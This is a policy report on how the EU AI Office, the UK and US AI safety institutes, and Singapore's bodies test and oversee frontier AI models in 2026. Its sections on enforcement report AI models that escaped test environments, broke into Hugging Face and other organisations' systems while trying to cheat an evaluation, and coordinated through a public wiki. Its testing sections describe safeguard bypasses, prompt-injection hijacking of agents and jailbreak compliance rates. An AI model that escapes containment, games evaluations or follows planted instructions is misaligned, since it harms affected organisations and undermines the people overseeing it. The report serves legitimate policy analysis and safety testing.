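On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. The title may mislead lawyers who know EU competition law, which lets a company leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine. The AI Act has no such exception, and refusing a request is punishable on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

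*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in recent months, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026).

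In August the Commission began by writing mainly to companies it knew less about. It did not say whether these included OpenAI and Anthropic. Christoph had seen two other ways for the office to begin, which were to question all signatories of the code routinely or to wait until something went wrong.

A case in September tested the duty to report. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the public confirmation. The code's longest deadline for a first report is 15 days. Whether OpenAI missed it depends on when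 the company filed and whether the episode counts as a serious incident, and neither is public.

On 11 September Regnier said that the Commission could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with particular incidents, and that a recall remained unlikely.

By then the cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission could demand it. The Commission has not announced any use of its power to evaluate models under Article 92 of the Act, so ENISA's tests should not be counted as the first such evaluations.

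OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents after incidents in the summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, which became public in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that Virkkunen gave some details on 9 October, when she opened the scientific panel's special meeting. The requests covered external evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

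In November the Commission sent both companies more specific follow-up questions, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not assume it had heard of them all. Members of the scientific panel had warned in October that many might go unreported.

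People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has announced no Article 92 evaluation, corrective measure or fine.

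Four months is not slow by the Commission's standards. The DSA's main duties for very large platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case under the law, against X, that December. It fined X two years later, in December 2025. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic took as long, a fine would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved would be several generations old. The Commission's other powers therefore matter more in the short term, especially binding commitments and interim measures.

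### The Hugging Face break-in and models before release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on the evaluation. Stan called the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

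Both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The answer will determine how much of a developer's work the AI Office can regulate.

Two provisions support a narrow reading. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 contains a similar exception. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If an unreleased model isn't legally a general-purpose model, Article 55 does not apply to it, and its developer cannot have breached that article by letting it escape.

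Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that legislators had never envisaged escapes during testing, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his argument and an unnamed Commission official's reply. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The break-in affected Hugging Face customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

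The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it is a weak legal argument. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when its models broke in. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

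Other parts of the Act give the Commission better arguments that the rules apply before a model's release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its marketing and use. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission once it knows a model will cross the threshold, which it can know before training begins. That duty would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission's guidelines accordingly treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the code has signatories evaluate models during development too.

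Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports both sides. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but repeats the exception for research before marketing. It also exempts a company's internal use of its own model, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. An unreleased model that a laboratory relies on to run a service it sells might therefore be covered, while one that is only being tested probably would not be.

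The wording alone seems to favour the narrow reading for a model that its developer has never offered in the EU. The broad reading better fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules, since a model can do damage before anyone buys access to it. EU judges give purpose considerable weight, so the outcome is hard to predict. The guidelines will not settle the question, since they are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ*.

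It may also matter whether the models were already on the EU market. Euronews reported that they were not at the time, but Stan described one of OpenAI's two models, Sol, as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling the same model in the EU, Article 2(8) would offer the company much less protection. If OpenAI was testing a new version, it and the Commission could disagree about whether that was still the same model.

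OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the July break-in would be retroactive. The duties in Article 55 had applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine only on 2 August 2026. This argument would not apply to a misleading answer to a request that the Commission sent in the autumn.

The Commission can investigate without first establishing that the rules cover testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, so they are already providers with duties to assess risks and keep those models secure. A model's escape during a test is evidence of how well the company's precautions work, and the same staff and procedures may protect the models it sells. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To bring a case on that basis, the Commission would have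 to show that the research exemption does not apply. A case about the models already on sale would avoid that problem, but the Commission would have to prove that the weakness extended to them.

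## Dedicated safety institutes: the United Kingdom and the United States

The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, but the British and American AI safety institutes have no such right, so they see only what companies agree to show them. The two institutes began with much the same job, but the British one is now far larger and, unlike the American one, still publishes its results.

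| | UK: AI Security Institute | US: CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the institute's website | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Decision by ministers; no power to compel companies | Decision by the Commerce Department; no power to compel companies |
| Budget | £66 million a year, before new money in the 2026 Budget | $10 million a year |
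| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, under agreements with developers |
| Options after a bad result | Tell the developer, brief ministers, publish | Tell the developer and other parts of government |
| Head in late 2026 | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors | The head of NIST, as acting director |

### What Britain's institute gave up with the word "safety"

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the investor Ian Hogarth chaired and staffed partly with researchers from AI companies and universities. Ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and asked it to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and to study the models' effects on society, including biased outputs.

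Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, narrowed this remit in February 2025. He announced the new name, AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reproduces the government's explanation that the name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office (the interior ministry).

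In the same announcement, the UK government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its staff would no longer concentrate on whether a model treats groups of people unfairly, for example when an employer uses it to sort job applications, or on which opinions a chatbot should be free to express.

The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It kept studying loss of control over AI, as well as some effects on society that have little to do with security in the usual sense. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it surveyed people in the UK and found that about a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year.

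Its leadership has changed too. At the end of 2025, Beaumont (2025) wrote *Our 2025 year in review* as director, a few months after joining. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director, a title he now shares with Nate Burnikell. That month the government made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung also became security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, a new body separate from the 2023 taskforce.

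### Money, staff and legal footing

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public supercomputers, which matters because testing an AI agent on long tasks takes a lot of computation.

The October 2026 Budget contained a further £120 million for the institute (Ingham, 2026, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*). HM Treasury presented the wider package as a way both to expand the AI industry and to protect the country from threats (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The £120 million may cover several years, so adding it to the £66 million may not give an annual budget. The government has also mentioned £500 million for testing advanced AI, but that sum includes cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

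The institute's place in government is unclear. Its website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). But by October 2026 there was a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which published a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, jointly with the Cabinet Office (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, has also issued several recent announcements about the institute. Ministers may have moved the institute, or its website may be out of date.

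The institute has no statutory power to test models. In November 2024 Kyle said he planned to make it an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers, and to make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) found in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still relied on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

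The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, is unlikely to do so. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computer systems. In October the government said it would explore using the bill to protect these services from AI systems that evade human oversight. That might require a hospital or a power company to prepare for an attack by an AI agent, but it would not by itself require the developer to let the institute test the agent.

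### A test from agreement to report

A pre-release test starts with a company's consent. The company tells the institute about a forthcoming model and gives the institute's staff access, usually through an online connection, so the weights stay on the company's computers. It may also provide a version without the normal safeguards. Testers can then assess separately how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed and how hard it is to make them fail.

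The testers then run the evaluation with Inspect, software that the institute wrote and released for anyone to use. In a typical cybersecurity task, the model controls a simulated computer and must find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a program. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, also use Inspect.

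OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of this work in September 2025. British testers had begun attacking its safeguards against biological misuse in May of that year. The company gave them prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models that do not refuse requests, and the reasoning of the automated monitor that detects dangerous conversations. This access let the testers see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company changed its systems in response to some of them.

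The company receives the findings first and decides what to do about them. It often summarises them in the model's system card, which developers publish when they release a model. The institute may also publish its own account. By the end of the 2025–26 financial year, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report.

If a company wanted to release a model despite an alarming result, the institute could warn ministers or the public, but it could not delay the release. In October 2026 Narayan appealed to developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he did not announce any power to stop them.

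On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had the institute publish a letter in which it had briefed him on growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham then offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but he left testing voluntary.

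### How the institute measures hacking ability

The institute grades its cybersecurity tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% by 2025. That year a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that might require ten years of experience. These figures come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the government summarised in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

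Short tasks leave out much of what makes a real cyberattack difficult. An intruder has to get into one computer, find passwords there, use them to reach another and remember what has already failed. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), institute researchers therefore tested models on two simulated networks. One resembled a company's network and took 32 steps to attack, and the other resembled the controls of an industrial plant and took seven.

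The researchers compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. They limited how much text a model could read and write during an attempt, because a model with more room to think and retry usually gets further. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. The best single attempt reached step 22, which the researchers estimated would take a human expert about six hours.

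No model in that comparison finished the attack. Within weeks, in April 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished it in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result shows what such a model could do to a poorly protected company, but is weaker evidence about a bank with a security team on duty all night.

The institute also tracks how long a task models can manage, measured by the time a person would need. The December 2025 press release said that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for some cyber tasks. By May 2026 the institute's estimate was five months, counting from late 2024, and the newest models were substantially ahead of that trend, as the AI minister told Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The difference is large. If a model can reliably do tasks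 that take a person one hour, then after a year

- doubling every eight months gives 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 hours;
- doubling every five months gives 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 hours.

Part of the gap may come from the starting date chosen and from how often a model must succeed at a task before the institute counts it as able to do that task. But the new estimate fits the results on the simulated networks, where progress was also fast.

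In biology and chemistry, models now outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. These results alone are weak evidence of danger, because knowing how to grow a virus is different from being able to do it in a laboratory. The institute therefore also studied people without relevant training and found that models helped them succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

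The results on safeguards were more encouraging. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a general method for getting past one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Testing can itself cause incidents. Narayan's September statement on AI agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended lists the AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported such cases. An institute that gives capable models hacking tasks needs secure test environments as much as developers do.

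### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute lost access to some of the models it most needed to test, because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

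That reason makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws. The US government might want to repair its own systems before more people could use the model, even people in an allied government. But the official also gave a broader reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the British testers.

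The White House reversed its request in October, according to an 11 October Telegraph report on which The Straits Times based *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A day later, Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*).

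Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report of the request and the press report of its reversal. The institute had missed at least one model before the first report, so the real gap was probably longer.

Until then, discussion of voluntary access had mostly been about whether companies would cooperate. This time the obstacle was a foreign government, and a British law would only partly remove it. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing if they want to sell them in Britain. But if the White House told the same developers to wait, they would have to disobey one government or delay their British release.

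Cavanaugh and Camilleri drew a different lesson, that the institute should depend less on early access. It could help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, for example by setting requirements for an accreditation body to check. It could also do more research on verification, which means checking whether a developer's claims about its systems are true. Both would be useful even if American companies stopped cooperating, but neither would let ministers know before a launch what a new model can do, and that was the main reason for setting up the institute.

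### An American institute inside a standards agency

The Commerce Department put its AI Safety Institute in NIST, an agency whose scientists work on measurement and help industry agree on standards. It announced the institute two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, but the institute received no power to make developers hand over a model.

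The US AI Safety Institute relied on agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it to research risks and safeguards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their own agreements in 2026.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it as part of NIST, and its existence did not depend on the order. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

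In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The centre would be the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested, and would lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. Within four months, both countries had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names but kept the tests for cyber and biological dangers. The British government continued to fund its institute generously while redirecting its work, whereas Lutnick presented the American change as a break with regulation.

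The Associated Press reported, in the story carried by ABC News, that the centre has about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If each employee costs $250,000 including overheads, $10 million a year pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. NIST can lend staff from its other programmes, but the centre could hardly run tests on the British scale without more money.

OpenAI has urged policymakers to give more funding and support to the centre, which tests the company's products. This may be in OpenAI's interest, because the tests are voluntary and can find flaws that it would want to repair anyway. A strong federal tester might also suit a company better than separate demands from many states.

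### What the centre found and published

In 2025 the centre's staff found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections would stop anyone from exploiting them. The centre's testers got around those protections by combining the weaknesses with a hijacking attack, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

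Conditions here were favourable for voluntary testing, since the company wanted the flaw gone and could remove it quickly. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if the centre found a danger that a company could remove only by postponing a profitable launch.

In its best-known published evaluation, in September 2025, the centre compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 sets of tasks. DeepSeek had no agreement with the centre, but the centre did not need one because DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the centre could run the models on its own servers.

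To test security, evaluators gave simulated agents ordinary jobs and planted malicious instructions, such as an order to send the user's password to an attacker, in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. When evaluators added a common jailbreaking technique to openly malicious requests, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

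These warnings are useful to anyone who builds products on DeepSeek's models. Evaluating DeepSeek also served the centre's new purpose of assessing rival countries' systems, and Lutnick used the results to argue for American AI. The evaluation would be more informative if the centre had published equally detailed results for the unreleased American models it tests. The centre stopped publishing evaluations in 2026.

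### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, an AI researcher, became director of the Commerce Department's centre in April 2026, and the administration dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and his departure became public on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

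The vacancy came at a bad time. An executive order now calls for developers to submit new models for voluntary review before release, and the centre has a role in that process. Around the time Fall left, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The acting director also runs a large standards agency, and so has limited time to negotiate with OpenAI about its next model.

In September, after reports about AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration did not say how it would check whether they complied. In October, his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

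### Closer to the White House

Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information, a technology news site, reported both the invitation and the planned move, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

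In November, two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, with informal reporting lines. The plan may have changed, or the sources may have described different stages of it. Either way, authority over the centre's work was moving from the Commerce Department to the president's staff.

A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult, so the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. This concern is reasonable, because if testers find that a new model can break into government computers, the officials who protect those computers need to know within hours. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

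Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, and that politics could influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that promotes the use of science in policy, said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would act in the public interest.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the halt to publication makes this hard to check. When the centre released its evaluations, outside researchers could repeat some of the tests and compare the results with a company's own claims. Now they would be unable to tell whether a report had been softened. Publishing at least a summary of each evaluation would answer much of the criticism without slowing decisions in the White House.

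Cairncross was helping to manage the American centre when his office sent the September request to withhold models from the British institute's testers. The administration planned for its own testers to go first, but they had an eighth of the British institute's funding and no permanent director. Any delay in their work would also have delayed the British testers.

### No settled place in law

In 2024, a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Either bill would have given the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

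The executive branch has since changed much about the centre without new legislation. Lutnick renamed it and changed its purpose in 2025, and Trump's "super intelligence" order led to another renaming in 2026, although Giella found that some federal agencies still write "AI". Officials have also rearranged its reporting lines and stopped its publications. The order on voluntary review gives the centre work but does not protect it, since a president can revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

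The centre also has more officials above it than before. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI "czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. Trump has since formally established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks. A law could settle which of these officials the centre answers to, what it must publish and how a director can be removed. Britain's institute also lacks such a law, and has so far depended on ministers who want it to grow.

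## Singapore: an AI safety institute beside an online-safety research centre

Singapore made an existing research centre its AI safety institute. On 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that both promotes and regulates the digital industry, gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). A week earlier, the government had officially launched CATOS, its research centre for online safety.

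The two centres are easy to confuse because each has S$50 million over five years and receives money through the National Research Foundation (NRF), the government's research funder. But CATOS is not an AI safety institute, and neither centre can give orders to companies.

| | Digital Trust Centre | CATOS |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Nanyang Technological University | Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), a government research agency |
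| Funders | IMDA and the NRF | The NRF, in a programme that the digital ministry leads |
| Budget | S$50 million over five years from October 2022 | S$50 million over five years, in a programme running from 2023 to 2028 |
| Start | Launch in November 2022 | Work from March 2023, official launch in May 2024 |
| Subject | Trust technologies, including AI safety | Harmful online content |
| Main products | Test methods and evaluation reports | Software that labels or analyses content: Provo, Sleuth and CrystalFeel Plus |

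### A trust-technology centre takes on AI safety

Josephine Teo, the minister who later launched CATOS, announced the Digital Trust Centre on 1 June 2022, almost six months before ChatGPT's release. Its subjects included trusted data sharing and digital identity, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. According to iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies*, Teo said new risks would emerge as technology changed, so Singapore should invest in methods that keep data private during analysis and methods that verify and explain how an AI system performs. AI testing was therefore one of several subjects the centre covered from the start.

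The S$50 million supports research grants, data-sharing experiments and the training of 100 researchers as well as AI safety work. At May 2024 exchange rates, it came to about US$7.4 million a year, which is less than the American centre's $10 million and has to cover more subjects. The Digital Trust Centre dates the grant from 1 October 2022, so its five years end in autumn 2027.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute is a partnership between IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre. According to the institute's website, IMDA is the lead agency, develops policy and deals with other countries' institutes. The Digital Trust Centre does the technical work together with IMDA. Outsiders may find it hard to tell who is responsible for what, since IMDA organised the institute's best-known tests.

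The institute mainly tests whether AI works safely in different languages and cultures, and how AI agents behave. The British and American institutes concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Singapore's choice suits a small institute. Most developers test mainly in English, while Singapore has four official languages and neighbours who speak many more. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the institute's staff ran the tests in all ten languages in a joint exercise with other national bodies.

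The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its South Korean counterpart set 12 realistic tasks for AI agents, in areas such as customer service. According to a summary published alongside the Singapore institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), the main finding was that an agent can complete a task correctly and still mishandle confidential data, which a test that scored only the finished work would miss.

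The institute also studies AI's effects on society, including emotional dependence and "cognitive offloading", in which people leave their thinking to a machine.

### Failures outside English

In November 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries to Singapore to look for cultural bias in four language models. Many were linguists or sociologists. Before the event, each country's experts had chosen the kinds of bias that concerned them most, which for Singapore were race, religion and socio-economic status. The participants then wrote prompts as ordinary users would, first in English and then in a language of their region. They did not know which company's model they were using. They flagged replies that seemed biased, and trained annotators decided whether to accept each case.

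Annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flagged replies as successes, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Participants needed only one prompt in 86.1% of these cases. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%.

The percentages are shares of the successes, so they do not show that the models were more than twice as likely to fail in regional languages. If 69.4% of the flagged replies were also in regional languages, the annotators would have accepted about 60% of them in both English and the regional languages. Comparing failure rates would require the number of prompts that participants tried in each language. IMDA also acknowledged that the participants' language skills influenced the result. Some of the judgements are debatable too. For example, asking which Chinese city is the richest counted as an effective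 way to get a biased reply, although the question can have a factual answer.

IMDA held a second exercise in January 2026, in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make simulated apps reveal protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who attacked the same app in two languages. The attack in English took 58 techniques and more than an hour. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the app revealed its secret immediately when the participant asked whether it knew any special words. This result comes from one person, and if the English attempts came first, the participant had already had an hour to learn how the app worked.

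A chatbot built for a real company also failed. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, had built it to explain benefits to staff and entered it in IMDA's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a scheme for testing AI products. Testers questioned the chatbot in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that when one of them asked in Thai about the stock exchange, the chatbot named particular securities in a way that could pass for investment advice. This suggests that a company should test a product in every language its customers or staff will use, even without knowing exactly how much worse the models are outside English, though it doesn't prove that this chatbot was safer in English.

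### What CATOS builds

A*STAR set up CATOS in March 2023 under the Online Trust and Safety Research Programme. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), formerly the Ministry of Communications and Information, leads the programme. MDDI's *Online Trust and Safety Research Programme* (2024) gave its initial budget as S$20 million and said more than 30 people, some of them adjunct members, were involved in the centre's work. According to Marketing-Interactive, Teo told Parliament in January 2024 that Singapore needed new capabilities to keep pace with scammers.

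The NRF added S$30 million at the official launch in May. MDDI's *Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) to Receive S$50 Million* (2024) lists the main uses of the new money: detecting hate and other harmful content, inviting outside research proposals, and building a sandbox where developers can test their tools under controlled conditions.

CATOS staff develop ways to detect harmful content, such as deepfakes and false claims. They study why people believe such content and whether warnings or corrections help. They also test "trust by design" technologies, which mark authentic content so that people can recognise it.

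Provo belongs to this last line of work. When a newspaper publishes a photograph, Provo attaches a signed label recording who published it, when, and what edits they made. Readers can see the label with a browser extension, and it disappears if someone alters the picture without authorisation. Koh (2025) reported in *Free tool to counter deepfake content to launch in 2026* that CATOS planned to release Provo free of charge. A label is good evidence of where a picture came from, but readers can infer very little from a missing label as long as most authentic pictures have none.

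CrystalFeel Plus analyses text for strong emotions, and a trial version also checks for hateful content. It uses a list of expressions from Singlish, Singapore's informal mix of English and local languages, which software trained on standard English might misread. Demand for such a tool may be growing. A*STAR Research's *Hidden hazards* (2025) cites an MDDI survey in which 42% of internet users said they had encountered content inciting racial or religious tension in 2024, up from 13% a year earlier.

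A*STAR's *AI for Online Trust and Safety (OTS)* reports six new technologies from CATOS, four of which other organisations have adopted. Users include the government technology agency GovTech, the broadcaster Mediacorp, the Defence Science and Technology Agency and the Public Transport Council. Thian's *Singapore launches Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)* notes that the transport council was already working with A*STAR before CATOS existed, using software that tracks strong emotions and possible falsehoods online. Some of the centre's success in finding users may therefore come from older A*STAR projects. The number of users is also little evidence of whether the tools have reduced scams or hate speech.

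### How Sleuth checks a video

In December 2023 a deepfake of Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, circulated on Facebook. It showed him promoting an investment platform supposedly designed by Elon Musk. Sleuth, which comes from A*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research and is part of CATOS's set of tools, can check a video like this in several steps:

1. An analyst submits the video.
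2. Separate detectors examine the face, the voice and the match between lips and sound. They look for small inconsistencies, for example in lighting or facial movement.
3. Sleuth marks the passages that seem altered, which helps if only part of a genuine speech is fake.
4. A fact-checking program compares the claims in the video, such as a promise of guaranteed returns, with reliable sources online.
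5. The analyst receives the result with supporting details.

A*STAR's *The Sleuth* reports an accuracy of at least 90% for the detection of manipulated faces, on a "blind" dataset. This is a good result for a tool that helps an analyst with suspicious videos, but it would not be good enough for scanning everything on a platform. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and that the detector is right 90% of the time about both fake and genuine videos. It would catch 90 fakes and wrongly flag 990 genuine videos:

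90 ÷ (90 + 990) ≈ 8%.

Only about one in twelve flagged videos would be fake. If people submitted only suspicious videos and half of those were fake, 90% of the flagged videos would be fake. The 90% accuracy figure also covers only faces. Accuracy may fall as new programs produce more convincing fakes, and Yang Yinping, the director of CATOS, has called detection a "cat-and-mouse game".

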